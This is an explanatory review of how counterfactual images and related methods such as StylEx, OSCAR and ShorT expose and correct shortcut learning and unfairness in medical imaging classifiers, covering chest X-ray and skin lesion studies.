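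In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) compared ways of explaining chest X-ray classifiers, including a counterfactual method. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart and added a confounder to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. The confounder was a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the X-ray. The test images contained it in the same proportion, so the AUC rose with contamination and did not reveal the shortcut.

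They evaluated six methods on images in which adding the confounder changed the prediction. Their main measure was

confounder sensitivity = confounder pixels among the 10% of pixels ranked most important / all confounder pixels

They also checked whether the explanation changed when they added the confounder.

The counterfactual method was latent shift, which edits a compressed version of the X-ray. Sun and colleagues plotted its scores without giving exact values. They instead recommended SHAP, which estimates the importance of image regions by hiding different combinations of them, and Attri-Net, a classifier with built-in explanations. In their example with vertical lines, only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way people could understand.

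This is a poor result for latent shift but not for counterfactuals in general, because Attri-Net also uses a counterfactual generator. The generator produces a map for each disease, and a simple formula turns the maps into a diagnosis. Latent shift may have struggled with thin lines because its autoencoder tends to lose fine detail, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

The scoring also suits heatmaps better than counterfactuals, because methods earn points for marking the right pixels but not for showing what changed there. The researchers already knew where the confounder was, so nobody had to discover it. Sun and colleagues regard experiments with human users as the ultimate test and leave them to future work.

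*Attri-Net* (2024) gives an example that would be hard for a viewer to miss. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays showing an enlarged heart. The model's summary map for that condition clearly showed the text. The map for edema showed it faintly, although the researchers had not linked the tag to edema, and they think this happened because the two conditions occur together. However, Attri-Net explains only its own diagnoses, so an auditor can't use it to examine another company's classifier.

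### What radiologists did with counterfactuals

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes the experiment in which a radiologist suspected that a classifier was relying on chest drains. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, reviewed 240 predictions, 40 for each of six conditions. Half were false positives. The radiologists saw each case once with three conventional heatmaps and once with a latent-shift animation, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

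Counterfactuals raised the experts' confidence in correct predictions by an average of 0.15 points (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false positives also rose, by 0.04 points, though this change could be due to chance. It would have fallen if the explanations had exposed the errors. The images helped most with lung masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. In some of these cases, the classifier had mistaken an implanted port for a mass, and the animation made the mistake obvious by shrinking the port.

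Judging whether a prediction is correct is different from finding a shortcut. If a patient with a collapsed lung has a chest drain, a classifier that relies on the drain will give the right diagnosis. Higher confidence in that diagnosis would be justified, but it would be misleading about how the classifier works. The study's best evidence that experts can discover shortcuts is therefore the radiologist's comment about drains, which is one person's suspicion about a shortcut that researchers had already documented.

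Doctors may also see an irrelevant cue and still follow the model's advice. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA*, clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases with the help of AI predictions. Systematically biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not prevent this, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Yet the explanations had highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports. The clinicians were focused on diagnosis, and an auditor with more time who was looking for shortcuts might do better. Still, the trial suggests that this search should not be left to doctors in everyday practice.

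A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study it rated most rigorous was an experiment in which 118 people saw either counterfactuals or one of two other kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts. Greater trust would also be a bad outcome if the model relied on a shortcut.

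### What interdisciplinary panels found with StylEx

The best case for discovery comes from Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They used StylEx, which changes one style coordinate of an image at a time, to study classifiers for eight tasks:

- **Photographs of the outside of the eye:** cataract, high blood sugar and low haemoglobin.
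- **Photographs of the retina:** smoking, high blood pressure and sex.
- **Chest X-rays:** any abnormality, and the patient's race.

A panel of engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist examined animations of the most influential changes. The specialist described what had changed, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier.

Some findings served as a check on the method because they matched signs doctors already use. The cataract classifier responded to spokes in the lens, and the classifier for abnormal X-rays responded to enlargement of the heart's left ventricle.

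For other attributes, the panels suspected that the classifier had learned patterns of care, data collection or social habits rather than the physiology of the condition.

| Prediction | Attribute and its effect | Panel's possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner raises the score | Eyeliner and low haemoglobin are both more common in women |
| High blood sugar | A thicker corneal arcus, a ring in the eye associated with age, lowers the score | The screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were healthier |
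| Abnormal chest X-ray | A change in exposure raises the score | Portable X-rays vary more in exposure and often show sicker patients |
| Black race | Higher collarbones lower the score | The mix of X-ray views differed between racial groups |
| Black race | Larger upper lungs lower the score | Groups may differ in environment, behaviour and screening for lung disease |

Nobody had to suggest eyeliner in advance. The software isolated a change that affected the classifier, and a person could recognise it at once.

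Lang and colleagues nevertheless call their interpretations hypotheses. They measured how the classifier's score changed when they moved a coordinate, but they had to use judgement to interpret what the coordinate represents and why it was associated with the label in the training data. The method was not designed to establish cause and effect, and unmeasured factors could explain an association. The panels included one clinical specialist for the eye images and one for the X-rays, so the study can't show whether other specialists would have described the changes the same way.

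The team had some evidence for the eyeliner hypothesis, since the same change also raised the classifier's prediction that the patient was female. A stronger test would be to draw eyeliner on real photographs and measure the score, then draw a similar line elsewhere on the face as a null edit and compare.

The collarbone finding shows how easily people can fit an explanation to a result afterwards. Collarbones appear higher in AP X-rays, which hospitals often take of patients in bed. Because Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates, the panel expected higher collarbones to raise the score for Black race, but they lowered it. The team then found that its dataset had a higher ratio of White to Black patients among AP images than among PA images. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a Google article with the same title as the paper, report that this difference matched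 the direction of the effect. The match makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the view. Switching each X-ray between the AP and PA views, as Xing and colleagues did in their effusion audit, would be a more direct test.

Even the description of an attribute can be uncertain. The paper links abnormality to overexposed, darker X-rays in one place and to underexposed ones in another. An auditor would have to determine which link is correct before testing exposure as a cue.

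The panels also identified possible signs of disease. Paler eyelid margins raised the classifier's score for high blood sugar, perhaps because diabetes affects oil glands in the eyelids. But the classifier had an AUC of only 0.70, and the oil gland explanation is untested. The procedure can therefore find either a shortcut or a new medical sign, and experts can't tell which from the image alone.

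These panels and the skin audit are good evidence that counterfactuals can lead experts to cues they had not listed beforehand. They do not provide a detection rate, because nobody had a complete list of the cues the classifiers used. To measure one, researchers could plant a visible cue without telling a group of radiologists or dermatologists what it is, then count how many find it with counterfactuals and how many with sorted images alone. None of the studies above did this.

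### Cues that people cannot see

Lang and colleagues found some attributes that their experts could not explain or even describe clearly, although the animations made the change visible. Other signals may produce no recognisable change.

Race is the best-studied example. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and obtained AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from other institutions. Radiologists generally believe that a person cannot do this. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65.

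The team tried to find the signal by removing parts of the image. In most cases, the networks performed almost as well on one ninth of an X-ray as on the whole image. They still performed well after filtering removed all recognisable anatomy, and they did better than chance on images only 4 pixels square. The team could not identify any specific feature that explained the results.

In the StylEx classifier that Lang and colleagues studied, more visible bones raised the score for Black race. But when Gichoya and colleagues removed bone-density information from two sets of X-rays, their networks still identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.945. They used different networks, so the StylEx classifier may still have responded to bones. However, a visible attribute that the StylEx panel identifies may be only a small part of the signal available to a classifier.

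Counterfactual images could be especially misleading when the shortcut is a texture that viewers cannot see. As with the faint changes in the DeCoDEx images, viewers may attribute its effect to the bones. The generator may also fail to reproduce the texture. Traces left by the scanner pose the same problem.

Targeted edits, such as RadCF's change of view, can still work if the auditor has a label for the attribute, because nobody has to see what changed. But the generator must then reproduce the invisible signal and change nothing else, which is difficult to verify.

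OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, doesn't need a generator. It compares the regions that three networks use. One is the classifier under audit, the second is a baseline trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and the third predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap of every test image for each network.
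2. Divide the images into matching regions and rank them by importance.
3. Take each region's median rank across all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Measure how closely the audited classifier's ranking matches the sex predictor's, after accounting for what each has in common with the baseline.

The last step uses a partial correlation. Let *r*_AS be the correlation between the audited classifier's ranking and the sex predictor's, and let *r*_AB and *r*_SB be their correlations with the baseline:

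ρ = (*r*_AS − *r*_AB · *r*_SB) / √((1 − *r*_AB²)(1 − *r*_SB²))

Suppose *r*_AS is 0.54 and *r*_SB is 0.6. If *r*_AB is 0.9, ρ is zero because 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the baseline accounts for the whole match. If *r*_AB is 0.3, ρ is about 0.47, so the audited classifier shares a pattern with the sex predictor that the diagnosis alone does not explain.

The researchers tested OSCAR on classifiers for pleural effusion. In the biased training set, 99.5% of the women's X-rays showed effusion and 99.5% of the men's did not. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. The partial correlation was 0.89 for a similarly biased Alzheimer's classifier that used brain MRI.

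The experiment also showed that finding information about sex inside a network is not enough to establish that the network relies on it. A simple formula could predict sex from the biased effusion classifier's internal values with an AUC of 0.92, and from the balanced classifier's with an AUC of 0.91. The partial correlation separated the two classifiers much more clearly.

OSCAR still depends on heatmaps, which may not show what the model actually uses. The images must also line up, so that the same region shows roughly the same anatomy in each patient. That requirement is reasonable for chest X-rays and aligned brain scans but would be difficult to meet with ordinary skin photographs. OSCAR's result is also a correlation between regions. Two networks could use the same part of the lung for different reasons, whereas a successful targeted edit shows that changing the attribute changes the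 score.

The auditor must also name the attribute and have labels for it. With those labels and a balanced test set, an ordinary subgroup test would also have caught the two biased effusion classifiers. Accuracy in the worst-performing group, defined by sex and diagnosis, was about 26% for one classifier and 35% for the other. OSCAR's main contribution is to indicate where in the image the shortcut may lie, and in the chest X-rays the locations it indicated were mostly spread across many regions.

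An auditor can run such tests for every attribute in the hospital's records, including scanner, ward and X-ray view, without suspecting any one of them. If a cue is neither recorded nor visible in the images, these tests and the experts will both miss it, though an external test may still reveal it.

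## When a cue the model uses counts as a shortcut

Among the cues the StylEx panels described, eyeliner looks like a shortcut, but pale eyelid margins may be a sign of diabetes. An auditor can't call a cue a shortcut just because the classifier responds to it.

### Encoding, dependence, justification and harm

Audits tend to conflate four claims that each require different evidence: that a network encodes a cue, that its output depends on the cue, that this dependence has no medical justification, and that it harms patients.

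| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a counterfactual image can add |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes the cue | A new output layer can predict the cue from the network's internal values | Little, because a network may encode a cue that never moves its score |
| The output depends on the cue | The score changes when only the cue changes | Direct evidence, if the edit has no side effects |
| The dependence is unjustified | Medical knowledge, and data on how well the cue predicts disease where the classifier will run | The size of the dependence, for comparison with those data |
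| The dependence harms patients | Errors on real patients and their consequences | Which decisions the cue can change |

A network can encode a cue without using it because two tasks can weight the same internal values differently, as *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* explains (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a network computes two values, *u* and *v*, that vary independently and equally widely. If the diagnostic score depends on *u* + *v* and *u* − *v* indicates the patient's sex, a new output layer can recover the sex perfectly, even though the score is unrelated to it.

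In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between what a model encodes and what it uses, on 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital. They took the internal values of six foundation models, subtracted the part a linear formula could predict from one patient attribute, and retrained the output layer that detects disease. Sex was easy to predict from the internal values, with an AUC of 0.94, but removing it lowered the AUC for disease by less than 0.001 on average. Removing heart failure, which was harder to predict (AUC 0.77), lowered the AUC for disease by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 attributes.

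These figures probably understate how much the model depends on each cue, because the retrained layer could compensate for a removed cue with other features, and a more flexible network could still predict sex from what remained, with an AUC of 0.97. Even so, the ranking shows that how easily a cue can be predicted is a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

Some researchers nevertheless count encoding itself as a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as any information about a sensitive attribute in the model's internal values beyond what the diagnosis explains. Under that definition, the network with *u* and *v* has a shortcut even though its diagnoses do not depend on sex. Müller and Berens instead define a shortcut as a cue that predicts the diagnosis but is not causally related to it. Their definition comes closer to the question of whether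 the model is justified in using the cue, but many cues have some causal connection to disease.

### Five disputed cues

Brown spots on the surrounding skin can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, so a classifier might reasonably score a lesion on spotted skin higher. But DeGrave and colleagues note that no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes these spots, and in their audit the spots lowered some classifiers' scores. A dermatologist who has already asked about sunburn could also count the same risk twice when using the classifier's score.

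Data on real patients could show how much weight a classifier should give the spots. Suppose that among lesions that otherwise look alike, 10% of those on clear skin and 18% of those on spotted skin are melanomas. The odds of melanoma are then roughly twice as high on spotted skin, a difference of about 0.7 in the logit. If adding spots with a targeted edit raises a classifier's logit by 2, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.45. The classifier is then giving a real risk factor about three times the weight that the data support. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) warn in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that overweighting an attribute at the expense of more direct evidence amounts to stereotyping.

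Hair and skin grooves may indicate where on the body a lesion is, and grooves also vary with age and sun exposure. A classifier that isn't given the body site might reasonably infer it from the skin, but hair is a poor substitute for a record of the site because people shave. Developers could check whether hair still predicts melanoma among real lesions from a single site. If it doesn't, they can give the classifier the site directly, and any remaining response to hair would be unjustified. If hair does still predict melanoma, it carries other information, which could be medical or an accident of how the clinic collected its images.

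A pink tint is the hardest cue to justify using. DeGrave and colleagues consider dependence on lighting or colour balance almost certainly undesirable. Pinkness can sometimes be a sign of inflammation, and a pink rim around a lesion may accompany melanoma, though irritated benign growths can have one too. If the tint covers the whole picture, photographing the same lesion under two lamps would settle whether it is a shortcut. The diagnosis is the same in both photographs, so if the model's decisions differ, one of them is wrong.

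A classifier can use the view of a chest X-ray in two ways. The heart looks larger in an AP view, so a sound classifier should allow for the view when it judges heart size. Allowing for the view keeps the diagnosis the same when only the view changes. A classifier may also treat the AP view itself as evidence of disease, which a view flip with RadCF aims to detect. This second use can also be defended, because hospitals take AP X-rays of patients who are too ill to stand.

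But the doctor already knows that the patient is in bed, and the link between view and disease depends on whom a hospital treats. Kim and colleagues used a collection with many intensive-care and emergency patients, and 60.5% of its images were portable AP X-rays. An outpatient clinic would have far fewer. Testing the classifier separately on AP and PA images from the hospital that will use it would show how well it detects disease when it can't use the view to tell patients apart.

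The hardest case is a second disease that really does occur with the first. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause edema, so a large heart makes edema more likely. In the study by Kim and colleagues, removing an attribute generally lowered AUC more when the attribute was more strongly associated with the finding, and the strength of that association explained about half of the variation in the drop. Much of what the classifiers used therefore reflected diseases that occurred together in the hospital's patients.

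A classifier that infers edema from heart size will tend to miss it in patients with normal hearts and report it in patients with large hearts and clear lungs. Whether heart size counts as a shortcut depends partly on what the score is for. If the score estimates whether the patient has edema, heart size is legitimate evidence. If it should describe only what is visible in the lungs, and a doctor will combine it with a separate score for the heart, heart size is counted twice. RoentMod could not add edema without enlarging the heart, but even a clean edit would show only how much the classifier relies on heart size. Error rates in real patients who have one condition but not the other would show how often that reliance leads to mistakes.

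### Varying how much age a model encodes

Age raises the same difficulty because it is a real risk factor for many diseases. Brown and colleagues therefore counted an effect of age as a shortcut only if it made the classifier less fair without improving its performance considerably, and they left the user to decide what "considerably" means. Their method, ShorT, tests for this by training many versions of a classifier that encode age to different degrees.

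Each version has a shared network with two output layers, one for the disease and one for age. During training, the program multiplies the age layer's correction to the shared network by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes the network to encode age, and a negative one pushes it to discard age. The team trained 125 versions, using 25 factors with five random starting points each.

The team then checked how well a new output layer could predict age from each network. For chest X-rays, always guessing the average age gave a mean error of 13.6 years, while a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. An ordinary classifier for pleural effusion had an error of 11.9 years, so it had encoded some age information even though it wasn't trained to predict age.

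To measure unfairness, the team fitted one curve to sensitivity by age and another to the false-alarm rate by age, then averaged the absolute values of their slopes. A value of 0.02 means that the odds of a positive result change by about 22% per decade of age. If versions of the model that encode more age are also less fair, the error in predicting age should have a negative rank correlation with unfairness.

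| Diagnosis and training data | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, data made more biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | Close to zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, skin images | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion experiments are good evidence that the method responds to a shortcut, because the correlation grew when the team strengthened the link between age and disease and disappeared when they removed it. The experiments also show that a model can encode age without producing large disparities across ages. Among versions that predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had an average disparity of 1.6% per decade, compared with 47% for those trained on biased data.

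Acne was meant to show the opposite case. The classifier encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive in older patients, but changing the encoding had no clear effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. They suggest other explanations, such as acne looking different in older patients or the training set containing too few of them. However, the acne result differs from the original effusion result mainly in that only the latter was statistically significant. The correlation was −0.18 for acne and −0.22 for effusion, which counted as a shortcut.

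The team also applied the test to race in a classifier for enlarged hearts and found that versions encoding more race information were less fair. The correlation was 0.47, positive here because a higher score meant more encoding. Some versions were fairer than the original with no loss of AUC, which makes the original's dependence on race information hard to justify.

ShorT does not measure the size of a shortcut's effect. It tests a way of training a classifier, not a finished product, so an outside auditor who cannot retrain the classifier cannot use ShorT. A targeted edit can test the finished product but does not directly measure fairness.

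### Changed decisions and unequal error rates

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. An auditor applies this idea to images by editing a patient's apparent sex or skin tone and checking whether the decision changes. Equalised odds, a standard for groups, instead requires the same sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate in each group.

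If darkening the skin in a photograph changes a classifier's decision, then skin tone, or something else the edit altered, affects its output for that lesion. Neither a changed nor an unchanged decision shows how error rates compare between skin tones. A classifier could make no use of skin tone and still miss more melanomas on dark skin because its training data included few such cases.

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such a mismatch in photographs of faces. They edited each person's apparent sex and tested classifiers that detect blond hair or smiling. One method trained the classifiers to give both versions of a face the same label. For blond hair, it reduced the share of decisions that changed with the edit from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the largest gap in error rates between men and women grew from 47 to 51 percentage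 points. For smiling, the share of changed decisions fell from 18.1% to 9.2%, while the gap grew from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

A classifier can pass the edit test and still make different errors for men and women if it relies on a feature that accompanies sex but that the edit leaves unchanged. Hair length is one such feature, because changing a beard or jawline doesn't alter it. Body site could have the same effect in skin images. If the dark-skinned patients in a collection more often had lesions on the soles of their feet, editing their skin tone would not reveal that a classifier performs poorly on soles.

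Jung and colleagues prove that if a classifier passes the edit test, its response to these accompanying features sets an upper bound on the gap in error rates. But the proof assumes that the sensitive attribute is unrelated to the correct label. This assumption often fails in medicine. For example, melanoma is more common in light-skinned people, and many diseases differ in frequency between men and women.

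Such differences also matter in a dispute over what counterfactual fairness requires. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm satisfying it also satisfies demographic parity, meaning that it gives each group the same share of positive decisions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) denies that the two standards are equivalent. If Rosenblatt and Witter are right, counterfactual fairness is a poor standard for melanoma classifiers, because an accurate classifier should flag a larger share of patients in a group where the disease is more common.

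Auditors need real patients with known diagnoses from each group to find out whether error rates differ. Even then, a gap may come from other differences between the groups, such as age or how common a disease is. In one of the datasets that Glocker and colleagues studied, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and 33% of their X-rays showed effusion, compared with 41% for White patients. When the team resampled the test images to even out such differences, part of the gap in error rates disappeared.

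### A balanced cohort of synthetic melanomas

Real collections often contain too few patients from some groups for such a comparison. Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, tried to fill this gap with synthetic images. They trained a diffusion model on the ISIC archive and prompted it to generate images of melanomas for every combination of two sexes, eight age groups and six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). They generated 850 images for each of the 96 combinations, or 81,600 in total. Each image shows a new lesion rather than an edited version of one patient's image, so the test compares groups.

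Watanabe and colleagues ran three publicly available melanoma classifiers on this cohort and on real melanomas from the MILK10k collection. In both sets, DeepGuide and MelaNet were more sensitive for men, and SkinLesionDensenet was more sensitive for women. They conclude that synthetic images can be used to test fairness, but their results for skin type do not support that conclusion well.

| Classifier | Least sensitive on, synthetic | Least sensitive on, real | Gap between best and worst type, synthetic | Gap, real |
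|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | Type IV | Type I | 3 points | 17 points |
| MelaNet | Type IV | Type V | 13 points | 34 points |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Type IV | Type I | 13 points | 15 points |

For all three classifiers, performance looked worst for type IV in the synthetic cohort but not in the real images. A developer who relied on the synthetic result would try to improve performance for the wrong patients. The real figures are also uncertain, because all three sensitivities for type I are exact multiples of one sixteenth and so may come from as few as 16 melanomas.

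The generator also did not make skin progressively darker from type I to type VI. Watanabe and colleagues point out that lighting and camera settings blur this order in real photographs too. But if the pictures labelled type VI do not show dark skin, good sensitivity on them is weak evidence of good sensitivity in dark-skinned patients. Using 81,600 images reduces random error but does not correct this bias. Because every image shows a melanoma, researchers also cannot use the cohort to check whether one group gets more false alarms.

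### Whether sex, race or skin tone can change alone

One objection to any edit of a demographic attribute is that the attribute cannot be separated from the rest of the person. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that before applying counterfactual fairness, one must choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes them close to the actual one. For example, if a man's chest X-ray is edited to look like a woman's, the pixels do not determine whether the edit should keep his height, his smoking history and the effects of his job, or change them to what is typical for women.

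Jung and colleagues listed nine facial features that people associate with sex, including facial hair, jawline and hairline, and asked annotators to judge edited faces by them. They later added makeup, although it is not a sex characteristic, because their image editor tended to remove it along with feminine features. Only 230 of the 720 edited faces in the larger set passed. In chest X-rays, Ibrahim and colleagues found that edits made without a causal model changed other parts of the image as well as the lungs, possibly because related variables had changed by mistake.

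Race is an even harder case. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) describe self-reported race as a social, political and legal construct, yet their audit edits it in chest X-rays. They assume that race is independent of everything else that determines the image, so a generator can change race and keep the rest the same. A statistical test then checks whether a classifier's outputs change. The assumption fails if the effects of poverty or unequal medical care are visible in an X-ray and differ between racial groups.

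On simulated data where Ma and colleagues knew which classifiers were biased, the test flagged 96.1% of the biased classifiers and 22.0% of those that hardly responded to the attribute. On two sets of real X-rays, it flagged about 96% of the strongly biased classifiers and 15% of the least biased. The real-image figures are weaker evidence because the team used their generator's representation of the images to decide which classifiers were biased. An error in separating race from anatomy could therefore affect both the test and the bias labels used to judge it.

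A radiologist also cannot check such an edit by eye, because researchers have not identified the features that networks use to predict race. The audit can support only the narrower claim that the diagnosis changes when a generator alters the patterns it associates with a racial label.

Skin tone is visible, but editing it alone may not produce a realistic image of a patient. If the software darkens the skin and leaves the lesion unchanged, the contrast between them falls, which could change the model's score. If it darkens both, the lesion's pigment changes too, as in the skin audit's brightness tests. An auditor can make both versions and report them separately, but needs photographs of real dark-skinned patients to know which one resembles the images a clinic will submit.

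## Correcting a model after an audit

Retraining a classifier to stop using a shortcut also tests the audit. If the shortcut is real, results should improve for patients whom the classifier misjudged because of it, such as people with unmarked melanomas. In the worked example with surgical ink, a successful correction should return the classifier to the AUC of 0.80 that it achieves from the lesion alone. That is a rise from 0.65 in the clinic where ink is uninformative but a fall from 0.95 in the archive, so a developer who looks only at the archive's test set will think the correction has failed.

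If retraining does not improve the classifier's accuracy on the patients it seemed to misdiagnose because of the cue, either it still relies on the cue or the cue was not the main cause of those errors. Repeating the counterfactual edits on the retrained classifier can distinguish between these explanations. An improvement may come from having more training images, regardless of what they show. A fair comparison therefore requires a second classifier, retrained on the same number of extra images but with the link between cue and diagnosis unchanged.

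### Adding edited images to the training data

In counterfactual augmentation, developers add correctly labelled edited images to the training data and retrain the model. They might remove the ink from a marked melanoma and keep the label "melanoma", then add ink to an unmarked mole and keep the label "benign". With enough such images, ink no longer predicts the diagnosis in the training data. If developers instead delete the cue from every image, as Nauta and colleagues did with colour charts, the classifier is unfamiliar with the cue and may still respond to it.

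Xing and colleagues tried augmentation on their effusion classifiers, which relied on the view of the chest X-ray. In the most biased training set, only 31 of 5,904 images were AP views with effusion. The team added view-flipped versions of the training images and compared this with two simpler remedies, upsampling (repeating images of the rare combinations) and ordinary alterations such as cropping and rotation. All three remedies produced training sets of the same size.

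| Training under the strongest bias | Decisions changed by a view flip | AUC, real images | AUC, view-flipped images | Difference in AUC between AP and PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.531 | 0.084 |
| Upsampling | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.581 | 0.030 |
| Ordinary alteration | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.528 | 0.036 |
| View-flipped images added | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.683 | 0.071 |

Augmentation nearly eliminated the classifier's response to view flips, which supports the finding that the untreated classifier relied on the view. The benefit to real patients is much less clear. The AUC on real images hardly changed. Upsampling did slightly better on AUC and on the difference between views, though the differences in AUC were within the variation between training runs. A more direct test would be the error rate among patients for whom the view is misleading (AP patients with effusion and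 PA patients without it), but the team does not report this.

The edits may have limited the benefit, since RadCF's view flip sometimes disturbs the signs of effusion and probably left some of the added images with the wrong label. To guard against the classifier simply adapting to the generator, the team used one version of RadCF to make the training images and another to audit the result. This was sensible, but two versions of the same generator may leave similar traces in their images.

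Cooke and colleagues used augmentation against a different shortcut, in which a model treats one disease as evidence of another. They generated 10,000 normal X-rays and used RoentMod to make 16 diseased versions of each. They added most of these images to a training set with real X-rays from 20,000 NIH patients. RoentMod often enlarges the heart when it adds edema, so the team could not label the hearts in those images as normal. Instead, they used the frequencies from their reader study as labels, giving each edema image a value of 0.92 for an enlarged heart. That value is right on average but wrong for the images in which the heart stayed normal.

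The team compared its augmented model with the TorchXRayVision model trained only on NIH images. On held-out NIH patients, the augmented model's AUC was higher by 0.03 (enlarged hearts) to 0.19 (edema). On a Spanish collection that neither model had trained on, its AUC was 0.01 to 0.11 higher for five of the six diseases and 0.01 lower for lung masses. These differences can't be attributed to the edited images alone, because other researchers had trained the comparison model with their own procedure and patient split. Ark+, which had trained on more real X-rays and no RoentMod images, outperformed the augmented model on five of the six diseases in the Spanish collection.

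When the team repeated its audit, adding one disease to an image raised the new model's scores for the others much less than before. But the model had also acquired a reverse shortcut and tended to score a disease too low when another was present. Each edited image had only one requested disease, so diseases seemed rarely to occur together in the training data. The low scores could harm patients with heart failure, who often have both edema and an enlarged heart. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several diseases to one image or recalibrating the scores.

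Fathi and colleagues used DeCoDEx, which changes the disease in an image without adding or removing the artefact. It can turn a healthy X-ray without a black dot into one with an effusion and no dot, which was the rare combination in their data. They added 200 such images to the dot dataset and 600 to the dataset with medical devices. They also tried combining the images with Group-DRO, the method that Kumar and colleagues used to train their control classifier. The table shows accuracy in the four rare groups.

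| Training | Effusion, no dot | Healthy, dot | Effusion, no device | Healthy, device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2% | 8.0% | 75.2% | 84.9% |
| Ordinary + DeCoDEx images | 12.1% | 53.1% | 76.3% | 85.9% |
| Group-DRO | 61.8% | 56.0% | 83.4% | 77.3% |
| Group-DRO + DeCoDEx images | 70.2% | 60.9% | 84.7% | 79.0% |
| Group-DRO + images made without the detector | 8.0% | 33.0% | 85.4% | 55.9% |

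With real devices, the DeCoDEx images added only one or two percentage points, whether the team used them alone or with Group-DRO. The gains were larger for the artificial dot, but most of the improvement for effusions without a dot came from Group-DRO. Adding the images to Group-DRO also lowered accuracy for healthy patients without a dot from 88.0% to 80.3%.

In the last row, accuracy for effusions without a dot fell from 61.8% to 8.0% after augmentation. This could be because the generator only added or removed the dot, and the altered images were added to the training data with the classifier's new decisions as their labels. A healthy chest with an added dot would then be labeled as an effusion, and retraining would strengthen the shortcut.

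### Asking a teacher whether the diagnosis changed

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) addresses this labelling problem by having a teacher judge each image. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a loop in which the classifier is the student:

1. Generate a counterfactual image for each training image.
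2. Show both images to the teacher, who decides whether the feature that defines the diagnosis has changed.
3. If it has not, mark the change of class as false and add the counterfactual to the training data with the original label.
4. If it has, mark the change as true. Delzer and Bender discard these images because they mostly belong to groups that are already well represented.
5. Retrain the classifier, generate new counterfactuals and repeat if necessary.

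Suppose a classifier stops calling a lesion malignant when an edit removes the photograph's pink tint. A dermatologist who still sees a melanoma marks the new prediction as wrong, and the edited image goes into the training data labelled as melanoma. The dermatologist only has to make a diagnosis, without naming the cue or suspecting it beforehand. The method can fail when an edit changes both the lesion and the tint, because the dermatologist then accepts the new prediction as correct and the classifier keeps relying on the tint.

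Progress is hard to measure because validation images usually share the bias of the training data. Bender and colleagues therefore use feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals, made from validation images, that the teacher accepts as true. It should rise as the classifier comes to rely on the features the teacher uses.

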